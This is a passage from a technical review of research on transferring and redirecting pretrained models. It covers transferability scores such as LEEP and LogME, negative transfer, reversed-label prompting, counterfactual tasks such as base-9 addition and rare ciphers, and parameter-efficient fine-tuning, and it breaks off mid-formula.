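LEEP = (1/n) · Σᵢ ln( Σ_z P̂(yᵢ|z) · θ(xᵢ)_z )

A network that can only tell cats from dogs could be given two tasks on the same four new pictures. One is to label them "lion" or "wolf", and the other is to label them "day" or "night".

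| Picture | Cat | Dog | Probability given to the correct animal | Probability given to the correct time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion by day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Lion by night | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Wolf by day | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Wolf by night | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The cat column adds up to 2.0, and the lions account for 1.6 of that, so P̂(lion|cat) is 0.8. P̂(lion|dog) is 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.2. For the first picture, the method gives "lion" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct labels gives a LEEP of −0.39 for the animals. For the time of day, LEEP is −0.69, about the same as for random guessing between two labels.

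LEEP uses only the network's final outputs, so the low score for day and night doesn't mean that retraining this network for that task would be difficult. Its inner layers might register brightness very well.

Swapping the names "lion" and "wolf" doesn't change the LEEP score, because the formula recomputes the pairing from the new labels. Task2Vec's embeddings don't change either. That makes sense for image classifiers, since developers usually replace the output layer, and an untrained layer has no old label associations to undo. But it means we can't learn from this kind of research whether reversing an objective takes a lot of retraining, which was the sharper test for neutrality.

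### LogME

LogME, by You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, works from a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its output layer. Suppose that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus some noise. With many features and few examples, some set of weights will fit the labels well by accident. LogME avoids this by averaging over all possible weights w:

p(y|F) = ∫ p(w) · p(y|F, w) dw

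F holds the features of all the examples, and y holds their labels. The formula has two settings, one for the spread of the weights and one for the size of the noise, and the method picks the values that maximize p(y|F). The score is the logarithm of that maximum, divided by the number of examples. It is high when the labels already depend on the features in a simple way.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on ten networks pretrained on ImageNet and nine image datasets. For each dataset, they compared LogME's ranking of the networks with their ranking by accuracy after fine-tuning. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The lowest correlation was about 0.5, and most were 0.7 or 0.8. By their estimate, this means the network with the higher score is the better one in at least 75% of pairs, and in 85 or 90%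 on most datasets. Scoring one network took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning it with a proper search for good settings took almost two days.

LEEP ranked the same networks partly in the wrong order on a collection of textures, whose classes have little to do with ImageNet's, but LogME still did reasonably well. So transfer to textures seems to depend on the network's features rather than the classes it learned to predict, which makes it a fairly general kind of reuse.

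LogME also works for language models, because it needs no old classes. Kaichao You and colleagues applied it to eight language models from 2019 and 2020, on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. It ranked the models in exactly the right order on three of the tasks. The choice of models weakens this as evidence for m. The eight included compressed versions of larger models and two sizes of the same design, so a score that tracked only general quality might have ranked them well.

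### How stable the scores are

The predictions are less dependable than those tests suggest. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) found that the choice of experiment largely determines which score looks best. The study compared scores including LEEP, LogME and NLEEP, a variant of LEEP that replaces the old classes with clusters of features. It used 715,000 setups, which varied the pool of pretrained networks, the target dataset and the measure of success. These setups recombine the results of about 440 fine-tuned networks, so they are far from independent.

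When the task was to label every pixel of a picture, the LogME score was the best at choosing among networks trained on different datasets in 56% of setups, and the NLEEP score was best in 4%. When the choice was among 19 architectures all trained on ImageNet, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. Changing the target dataset disrupted the rankings of the scores most. On the pixel-labelling tasks, their ranking on one target had an average correlation of only 0.23 with their ranking on another.

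Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, found that the scores also vary with the sample of target data used to compute them. They tested seven scores on eight sets of medical images, with networks trained on other medical images or on ImageNet as the sources, and computed the scores on several random samples from each target. For breast ultrasound, LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells as the best source on some samples and the worst on another. Those samples had only about 27 images each, so some instability is unsurprising. But even with all the target data, the scores agreed poorly with the results of fine-tuning.

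The fine-tuned results were unstable too. The blood-cell network came third, sixth or tenth for breast ultrasound depending on which pictures the researchers used. The results from different sources were also often very close. On the blood-cell pictures themselves, every source led to a result between 0.997 and 0.999 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of the classes. When results are this close, a score's failure to predict their order matters little.

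Near-ties between sources as different as chest X-rays and skin photographs may not support target-neutrality. Claßen and colleagues retrained all the parameters on about 12,000 target pictures, which may have been enough to produce similar results from any starting point. Where the sources did differ in performance, their similarity to the target did not reliably predict which worked best. Three of the datasets consist of abdominal CT scans with the same number of classes. With one of them as the target, the other two were the best sources by accuracy. With another, they came ninth and eleventh out of twelve. With the third, one came second and the other eleventh, behind networks trained on retinas and skin.

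### Similar, or similarly hard

Similarity between two tasks can predict how much training a network needs to move from one to the other, because the network reuses its skills or because similar tasks tend to be similarly hard. A network that is good at distinguishing finches might learn quickly to distinguish sparrows only because small birds are easy to tell apart, in which case an untrained network would also learn both tasks quickly.

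This problem seriously affected the early results for LEEP. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from a collection of small photographs. The correlation between LEEP and the accuracy of the retrained networks was between 0.94 and 0.98. But a task with 100 classes is harder than one with two, regardless of what the network learned before.

Agostinelli and colleagues checked how much of this success came from the number of classes. With tasks of the same kind, they compared the established scores with one that simply counts the classes. LEEP had an average rank correlation of 0.876 with accuracy, and counting had 0.866. When they gave every task the same number of classes, which made counting useless, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.424, and the best score in the comparison reached 0.543. LogME's correlation rose from −0.781 to 0.462. Most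 of LEEP's apparent power in the original design therefore came from e(t), the ease of the target. Even the correlation that remained isn't purely a measure of reuse, because tasks with equal numbers of classes can still differ in difficulty.

Another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments controls better for task difficulty. Every task had five classes with 50 pictures each, and they measured how far the fine-tuned network's accuracy rose above that of a network trained from scratch on the same task. On tasks with higher LEEP scores, the fine-tuned networks caught up sooner and ended further ahead. If high scores had only marked easy tasks, the networks trained from scratch would have benefited too, and there would be no reason for the gap to widen. This is modest evidence for reuse, because it rests on averages over groups of tasks and on a gap in accuracy rather than the number of examples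 saved.

Comparing networks on a single task avoids the problem of task difficulty but brings in q(s), since some networks are better at everything. Reuse predicts that different networks should suit different tasks, whereas neutrality doesn't. *Taskonomy* gives the clearest example. You et al. found a much smaller effect among three networks trained without labels. The network that was best at identifying aircraft was second best at measuring the position, size and angle of simple shapes, with an error of 0.050 against 0.047 for the best.

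### Negative transfer

Earlier training sometimes worsens performance on a new task. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, describe negative transfer as occurring when data or knowledge from the source reduces performance on the target. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, complained that researchers usually left the term informal, and proposed a formal definition. Any precise definition needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same learner with the same target data but without the earlier training.

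Achille and colleagues' definition of the distance between two tasks makes the comparison explicit:

D(a → b) = (E[ℓ_{a→b}] − E[ℓ_b]) ÷ E[ℓ_b]

ℓ_b is the final error on task b when training begins from some fixed starting point, and ℓ_{a→b} is the error when the network has learned task a first. A value of −0.5 means that learning a first halves the error. A positive value is negative transfer, as long as the fixed starting point is an untrained network. If it is a network that has already learned something else, a positive value shows only that the detour through a did harm.

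Negative transfer could not happen under strict target-neutrality, and neither could the ossification of the small Python models. The reuse reading allows negative transfer, since a habit that helped with the old task might get in the way of the new one. Wang and colleagues report that the harm arises when the source is less related to the target, and that their method for filtering out unrelated source data largely prevented it on four benchmarks. That fits the reuse reading, because removing unrelated data would not help if relatedness made no difference.

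Transferability estimates cannot predict negative transfer. Claßen and colleagues point out that these estimates rank the available pretrained networks on the assumption that using one will be better than using none. On the three sets of CT scans, networks that other researchers had trained on the target data alone performed better than every network that Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned. The differences were minimal and the two groups used different setups, so this is at most weak evidence of negative transfer.

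### ImageNet networks and medical images

Medical images are a good test because developers often start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs look nothing like most scans. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that pretraining on ImageNet improved performance very little on two large medical imaging tasks, and that small, simple networks did about as well as the standard large ones. The pretrained networks weren't worse, so this isn't negative transfer, but it is close to the point where earlier training stops helping.

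Raghu and colleagues' explanation for the differences that did appear complicates the choice between neutrality and reuse. Some of these differences came from the standard networks having far more parameters than the tasks needed. They also found a benefit that comes from the scale of the pretrained weights and doesn't depend on features. A network trains badly if its initial parameters are much too large or too small, and pretraining leaves them at workable sizes. This benefit involves neither a reused skill nor a competence that could serve any goal. But it would help with many different targets, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a general component of competence.

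*Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) attributes ImageNet's mixed record in medicine to a mismatch with medical images, particularly grey-scale ones, and notes better results on colourful ones. Claßen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Measured by accuracy, ImageNet was the best source for blood cells and for skin photographs, where it reached 87% against 81% for the next best. But it was also the best for breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, which are grey. It did not lead on the CT scans or the retinal scans.

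The four targets on which ImageNet came first were also the four with the fewest training pictures. Hernandez and colleagues similarly found that pretraining matters most when data for the new task is scarce, which may help explain why Raghu and colleagues saw so little gain on large tasks. Dataset size can't fully explain ImageNet's results, because the largest of those four targets has only about a thousand fewer pictures than the smallest of the others. The comparison also has no untrained baseline, so it shows when ImageNet beat other sources but not how much it helped.

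### More pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In these cases the harm comes from what the network learned first. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the amount of pretraining can also do harm. They trained two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They call the effect "catastrophic overtraining", although the loss in this example is small.

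The result shows that the last 0.7 trillion tokens of pretraining made the model a worse starting point. It does not show negative transfer in the strict sense, where pretraining as a whole does harm. Both versions had a vast amount of pretraining, and nobody would expect an untrained network to learn much from instruction data alone. The result still counts against the assumption that a more competent model is always at least as easy to redirect.

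Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to sensitivity. Their experiments and theoretical analysis suggest that longer pretraining makes a model's performance more fragile under changes to its parameters, including those from fine-tuning. The Fisher information F, which Task2Vec uses, gives one way to picture this. If fine-tuning shifts the parameters by a small amount δ, the model's predictions change by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀFδ, so when F is larger, a shift of the same size does more damage to the model's earlier abilities. This differs from ossification, in which the parameters are hard to move away from where pretraining left them, because here the parameters move easily and the model loses abilities as they do.

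If the sensitivity is as broad as Springer and colleagues describe, redirecting an overtrained model does some damage even when the new objective is perfectly familiar. That would contradict the strict form of target-neutrality. But the explanation doesn't depend on whether the model already has the right skills, so it isn't evidence for the reuse reading either. Similarity might still matter through δ, because an objective far from the pretraining data probably requires a larger change to the parameters, which would do more damage. OLMo-1B's loss after instruction tuning can't show whether that happens, because following instructions is only one objective, and a fairly familiar one.

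## Prompts with reversed labels and changed rules

The research on image classifiers couldn't show whether reversing an objective is hard, because a new output layer has no old labels to unlearn. A language model answers in words whose meanings it learned in pretraining, so researchers can put a reversed task in a prompt and count how many examples the model needs before its answers change.

### Random labels

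A few-shot prompt for judging film reviews contains example reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". Researchers call the model's use of these examples in-context learning. To find out how much of it is learning, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels with random ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

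Changing other parts of the prompt lowered scores more. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups when the example texts came from an unrelated collection, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the label words and the models predicted labels directly from the text. The examples therefore seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to format them. This evidence supports the reuse reading, that the prompt helped the model recognise a task it had already learned.

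But random labels don't set a new objective. Min and colleagues scored the answers against the correct labels, so a model could ignore the labels in the prompt without lowering its score. If a model's competence is neutral between targets, the model should be able to follow a consistent new pattern, but random labels don't contain one.

The result also depended on the size of the test. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated it with as many examples as the models could take in, and measured the probabilities behind the answers as well as their accuracy. When a model could do a task, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. They did so on all nine tasks for LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters. On film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying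 a typical probability by 0.6. Kossen and colleagues point out that only one of the models tested earlier had more than 20 billion parameters, and that larger models react more to random labels.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, marking every positive review "negative" and every negative one "positive". They gave 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score below 50%. Averaged over six tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It therefore gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time, 12.8 points less often than it had given the ordinary answer before the labels were reversed. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of GPT-3, with 175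 billion parameters, fell only to chance.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the tasks. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's code-davinci-001 did no better than guessing, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with scale.

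The trend with size has held up better than the idea of a threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that in other model families too, larger models were easier to reverse, both before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't do this, and reports an "override rate" of exactly zero for them. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. In the same experiment, about 52% of answers on two sentiment tasks matched the reversed labels, which is what guessing would produce.

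In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished two things a model might be doing. In task recognition, the model uses the texts and the set of labels to identify a familiar task, then applies what it learned in pretraining. Shuffling the labels among the examples would therefore make no difference. In task learning, the model learns from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels, and learning with numbers that they reassigned to the classes for each prompt.

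Both tests covered 16 datasets and three families of models. Recognition worked even in the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters and beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. Recognition barely improved with more examples or larger models, while task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as labels as they did with the ordinary labels. Task learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

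Pretraining text contains plenty of praise and complaint, so the only new thing in these prompts was which label went with each. With two classes, that is a single bit of information. Task learning, in which larger models could apply the same competence to whatever labels the researchers chose, is therefore weaker evidence of growing neutrality than it seems. Pan and colleagues allow that it might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new pattern back to concepts it already has.

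Kossen and colleagues asked models to learn a distinction that was itself new. They took private messages between two members of the team, which could not have been in any training data, and had models use labelled examples to tell who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. The models had surely learned something general about writing styles, but not these two people's styles, so it is hard to explain the result as reuse of a narrow skill.

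How readily a model follows reversed labels also depends on what developers do after pretraining. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had been through instruction tuning. With fully reversed labels, a PaLM model's accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas none of the tuned versions fell below guessing. Yet the tuned versions were better with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the fine-tuning data contained none. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining. If so, neutrality between labels is partly a result of training,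 and developers can strengthen or weaken it.

### A preference that remains

Large models can follow reversed labels, but they need more examples and are less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues added reversed examples until the models' inputs were full, and accuracy rose well above guessing. But the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, levelled off higher than with ordinary labels. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, it stayed 0.17 higher on film reviews, where an even split between the two answers would give an entropy of 0.69. On news stories with four topics, it stayed 1.00 higher, where an even split would give 1.39. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once they had seen many examples.

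As a control in the same experiment, Kossen and colleagues also labelled the two classes A and B, or B and A. The models learned these two versions equally easily, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the reversed ones. All four versions require the same distinction between texts and would be equally hard for an untrained network to learn. Target-neutrality is compatible with the models learning ordinary labels faster than A and B, because a word like "positive" already states part of the objective, but not with their learning reversed labels more slowly than A and B. The examples have to convey one bit for both the A and B labels and the reversed labels, so the extra examples that reversed labels need must go towards overcoming an association from pretraining.

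Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt cannot fully overcome such preferences. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because it extrapolates from curves that flattened before the input limits of models from 2023. Higher entropy also doesn't always mean more wrong answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model did adopt reversed labels for financial news after enough examples, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The reuse reading would predict this, because people often write in character and rarely call good news bad. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

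Fine-tuning appears to remove much of a model's resistance to reversing the label meanings it learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and swapped "yes" and "no". Prompting alone, which leaves the parameters fixed, did badly on the swapped version. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the prompt also included examples.

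### Addition in base 9

Changing a rule of the task requires more of the model than reversing a label, because the model has to work out a different answer instead of just renaming the same one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called the results counterfactual tasks.

One of them was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where each column counts up to eight before carrying and the second column stands for nines instead of tens. To add 46 and 38, one starts with 6 + 8, which is fourteen, or one nine and five left over, so one writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column, 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight, and the answer is 85. In base 10, the answer would be 84. The method is the same in both bases, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

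GPT-4 added correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% of the time in base 9 when it was asked to think step by step but given no examples. To check that it had understood the prompt, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, which requires carrying at the right point. It got 90% of these right, so most of its failures at addition can't be due to misunderstanding what base 9 is.

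Adding worked examples to the prompt gives something close to a redirection cost. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

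To reach 80% accuracy, GPT-4 needed no examples in base 10, one in base 8, eight in bases 9 and 16, and 16 in base 11, though it almost reached 80% in bases 9 and 11 with half as many. Familiarity explains this order better than similarity to base 10 does. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10 but needed at least as many examples. Base 16 is a partial exception, because a single example lowered GPT-4's accuracy there. This also happened in base 11, and Wu and colleagues suspect the reason is that both bases use letters as extra digits.

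Just sixteen examples reduced the gap between bases 9 and 10 from about 60 points to 11.5. But the gains shrank as examples were added, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap completely.

GPT-4's accuracy dropped similarly on the other tasks. It wrote correct programs 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% of the time in an invented version that counts list positions from one instead of zero, on 53 problems where that difference matters. It judged whether short chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy. When knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 could state the new squares without error, so it had the information that defined the new objective but couldn't use it to judge the openings.

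The models performed better than chance on most changed tasks, and those that did well on the usual version tended to do well on the changed one, so Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the models only recite. These results suggest that part of the skill carries over between rules and part is tied to the usual conditions. Strict target-neutrality requires that none of the skill be tied to the usual conditions, and some of GPT-4's clearly was.

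### Common ciphers and likely answers

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 sentences in all 25 possible shifts, each time naming the shift and showing one example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. People use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people use 13 on message boards to hide text such as spoilers.

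A smaller change to a word game had a similar effect. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "-ay". McCoy and colleagues invented a version called Boar Etruscan that adds "-uv" instead. GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. Pig Latin also has several real variants, which differ in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. Across four of these, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23% for the variant that appears least often in a large collection of text to 42% for the most common.

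Accuracy depended on the answer as well as the task. When decoding a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary news sentences right, but only 13% of sentences made of improbable words in scrambled order. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

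If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every answer but the correct one, and that answer's probability as a piece of text wouldn't matter. If the decoding is uncertain, several answers remain possible and the second factor helps decide between them. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The reply is fluent but shares little with the input beyond the lengths of some words. McCoy and colleagues use the rule to describe the problem a text predictor has to solve, and don't claim that the network calculates these factors.

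The second factor has the same role as ρ in the formula for reinforcement learning. In both cases, pretraining has less influence as the evidence for the new objective gets stronger. For rare ciphers, GPT-4's decoding provided so little evidence that the familiar distribution dominated the output.

### Reasoning models

Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, but could manage with enough time. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Writing out these steps gives the models the time that GPT-4 mostly lacked.

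*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests from *Embers of Autoregression* on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 improved greatly on many of them, but it still did better on common tasks and likely answers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that automatically writes instructions for a task, and its test tasks include shift ciphers. The instructions helped more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because they spelled out what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. They also improved the results of weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. Part of the disadvantage of rare shifts may thus come from how the objective was stated, because the prompt left out a procedure the model needed.

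Reasoning doesn't always weaken a model's old habits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 slightly altered versions of well-known mathematics problems and puzzles, and the models often fell back on the solution to the original. One prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In its reasoning, the model dismissed this statement as a typing error and went on to solve the Tower of Hanoi. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models formal rules that changed what operators such as + do, and concluded that the models relied on their priors rather than on those rules.

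*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests a more recent model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, with reasoning switched on and off. The task is to predict how software will respond after someone has changed its behaviour. On steps where a change took effect with a delay, the model was right 54.1% of the time without reasoning and 78.4% with it. That is a difference of only nine correct predictions out of 37, and the researchers call the test preliminary. Reasoning added an average of 2,567 tokens per prediction.

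Those tokens should be included when measuring how hard it is to redirect a model, as an example in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) illustrates. A model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It converted them to 48 and 35, added these in base 10 to get 83, and converted the result back to 146. The answer is correct, but the model reached it by turning the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The conversions weren't necessary, since adding column by column takes no more steps in base 7 than in base 10. This extra work would show up in a count of tokens but not in a count of correct answers.

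It is hard to say how much of the original gaps remains. The o1 study used the same tests as before, but most later studies use other tasks or prompts, so their results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's. The evidence supports only a weaker claim, that reasoning models do much better under unusual rules but the preference for usual ones had not disappeared by 2025.

### Harder, or only rarer

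Some of the changed rules may be harder. If so, the extra examples and tokens would be work that the objective requires, which is consistent with target-neutrality. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of each pair of tasks, but admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. Naming a note of a tune in an unusual key might take two steps, since musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues answer that a model could also store the tune as a series of intervals, which would make every key equally easy. A model that has to go through the usual key depends on that key, just as the model that converted from base 7 depended on base 10.

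Their choice of bases also answers part of the objection. GPT-4 did far worse in both base 9 and base 11 than in base 10, which shouldn't happen if difficulty simply rose or fell with the size of the base. A shift of 2 likewise lies between two shifts that GPT-4 handled well. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) argues that all shifts require the same abilities, and McCoy and colleagues add that any difference should favour small shifts, which involve less counting. They also ruled out trouble with spelling, which can affect models that read tokens rather than letters, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

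A prompt can also keep the same rule and change only the notation. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models do arithmetic better when the numerals appear in scripts and formats that are common in the training data. The sums are the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But rare scripts may split into more tokens, which would give the model more to process.

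Section 1 proposed measuring difficulty by how much training an untrained network needs, and that measure gives the objection some support. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to calculate 3n + 1 for a number n written in various bases. The transformers needed several times fewer training examples in bases divisible by three than in others. For 5n + 1, the bases divisible by five were the easier ones. Difficulty can therefore change sharply from one base to the next, so showing that the bases on either side of 10 are harder isn't enough to answer the objection.

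However, this advantage comes from how carrying works when multiplying by three or five. Adding two numbers involves no fixed multiplier, so base 10 has no obvious advantage there. Among bases with the same carrying advantage, those with fewer digit symbols needed fewer examples, apparently because there were fewer patterns to cover. If that also holds for addition, base 9, with 81 pairs of digits, should be slightly easier for an untrained network than base 10, with 100. GPT-4 instead scored 60 points higher in base 10, and the likely cause would then be its pretraining.

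## Redirecting a model by changing a handful of parameters

Several teams have looked for the smallest change to a model's parameters that will redirect it. The smallest they had found was a few hundred numbers in 2020 and thirteen by 2026. A believer in target-neutrality can compare those thirteen numbers to an address typed into a navigation app. A defender of reuse can reply that thirteen numbers could only have activated something the model had already learned.

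### Random directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a few thousand labelled examples are enough to fine-tune a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. They restricted training to a small random slice of the possible changes:

θ = θ₀ + P·v

θ₀ holds the pretrained model's D parameters, v is a list of d numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that turns those d numbers into a change to all D parameters. Training adjusts only v. Every parameter can still move, but only in d directions that nobody chose with the task in mind. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning is the task's intrinsic dimension for that model. The measured value is an upper estimate, since well-chosen directions would presumably do the job with fewer.

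The table gives the intrinsic dimension of two tasks for BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that learned by filling in missing words. In both tasks, the model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Paraphrases (3,700 examples) | Duplicate questions (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
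| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, but training just 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy achieved by adjusting them all. The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds because it applies to accuracy, not to improvement over guessing. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the small update has to reach only 76.5%, which is about three quarters of the way from random guessing to 85%.

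Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks at intervals during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, and it was higher for hard tasks than for easy ones throughout. Across a range of published models, it also fell as the number of parameters rose. Training one design at many sizes was too expensive, however, so the models they compared also differ in their data and training methods. They suggest that pretraining builds something like a code in which ordinary language tasks have short descriptions, and that a larger model provides a better code. This is more an interpretation than a tested mechanism.

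Both readings predict these falling numbers. All six tasks were about the meaning or sentiment of English text, which the models were pretrained on, so the experiment includes no target for which the two readings predict different results.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common adapter design with two thin matrices, here B and A, for each frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + B·A

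If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of one, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they contain 8,192. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut GPT-3's trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the four models tested.

In a rank-one adapter, A measures how strongly one pattern is present in a matrix's input, and B adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this simplicity to study what training had added. They fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, rank-one adapters on 448 matrices achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full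 fine-tuning. The 73% is from a 30-problem competition, where the original model solved 7 problems, the adapted one 15 and the fully fine-tuned one 18.

The 448 patterns included single-letter variables and the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to check their work. The adapters responded more often than ordinary neurons in the same model to mathematical symbols, instructions and words that steer an argument. This looks more like a set of cues for when to reason than like mathematical knowledge. But Ward and colleagues relied on a language model to describe the patterns, and their attempts to steer the model along the corresponding directions were inconclusive.

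### Thirteen parameters

Even a rank-one adapter needs about 3 million parameters for a model with 8 billion. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + U·S·(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)·Vᵀ

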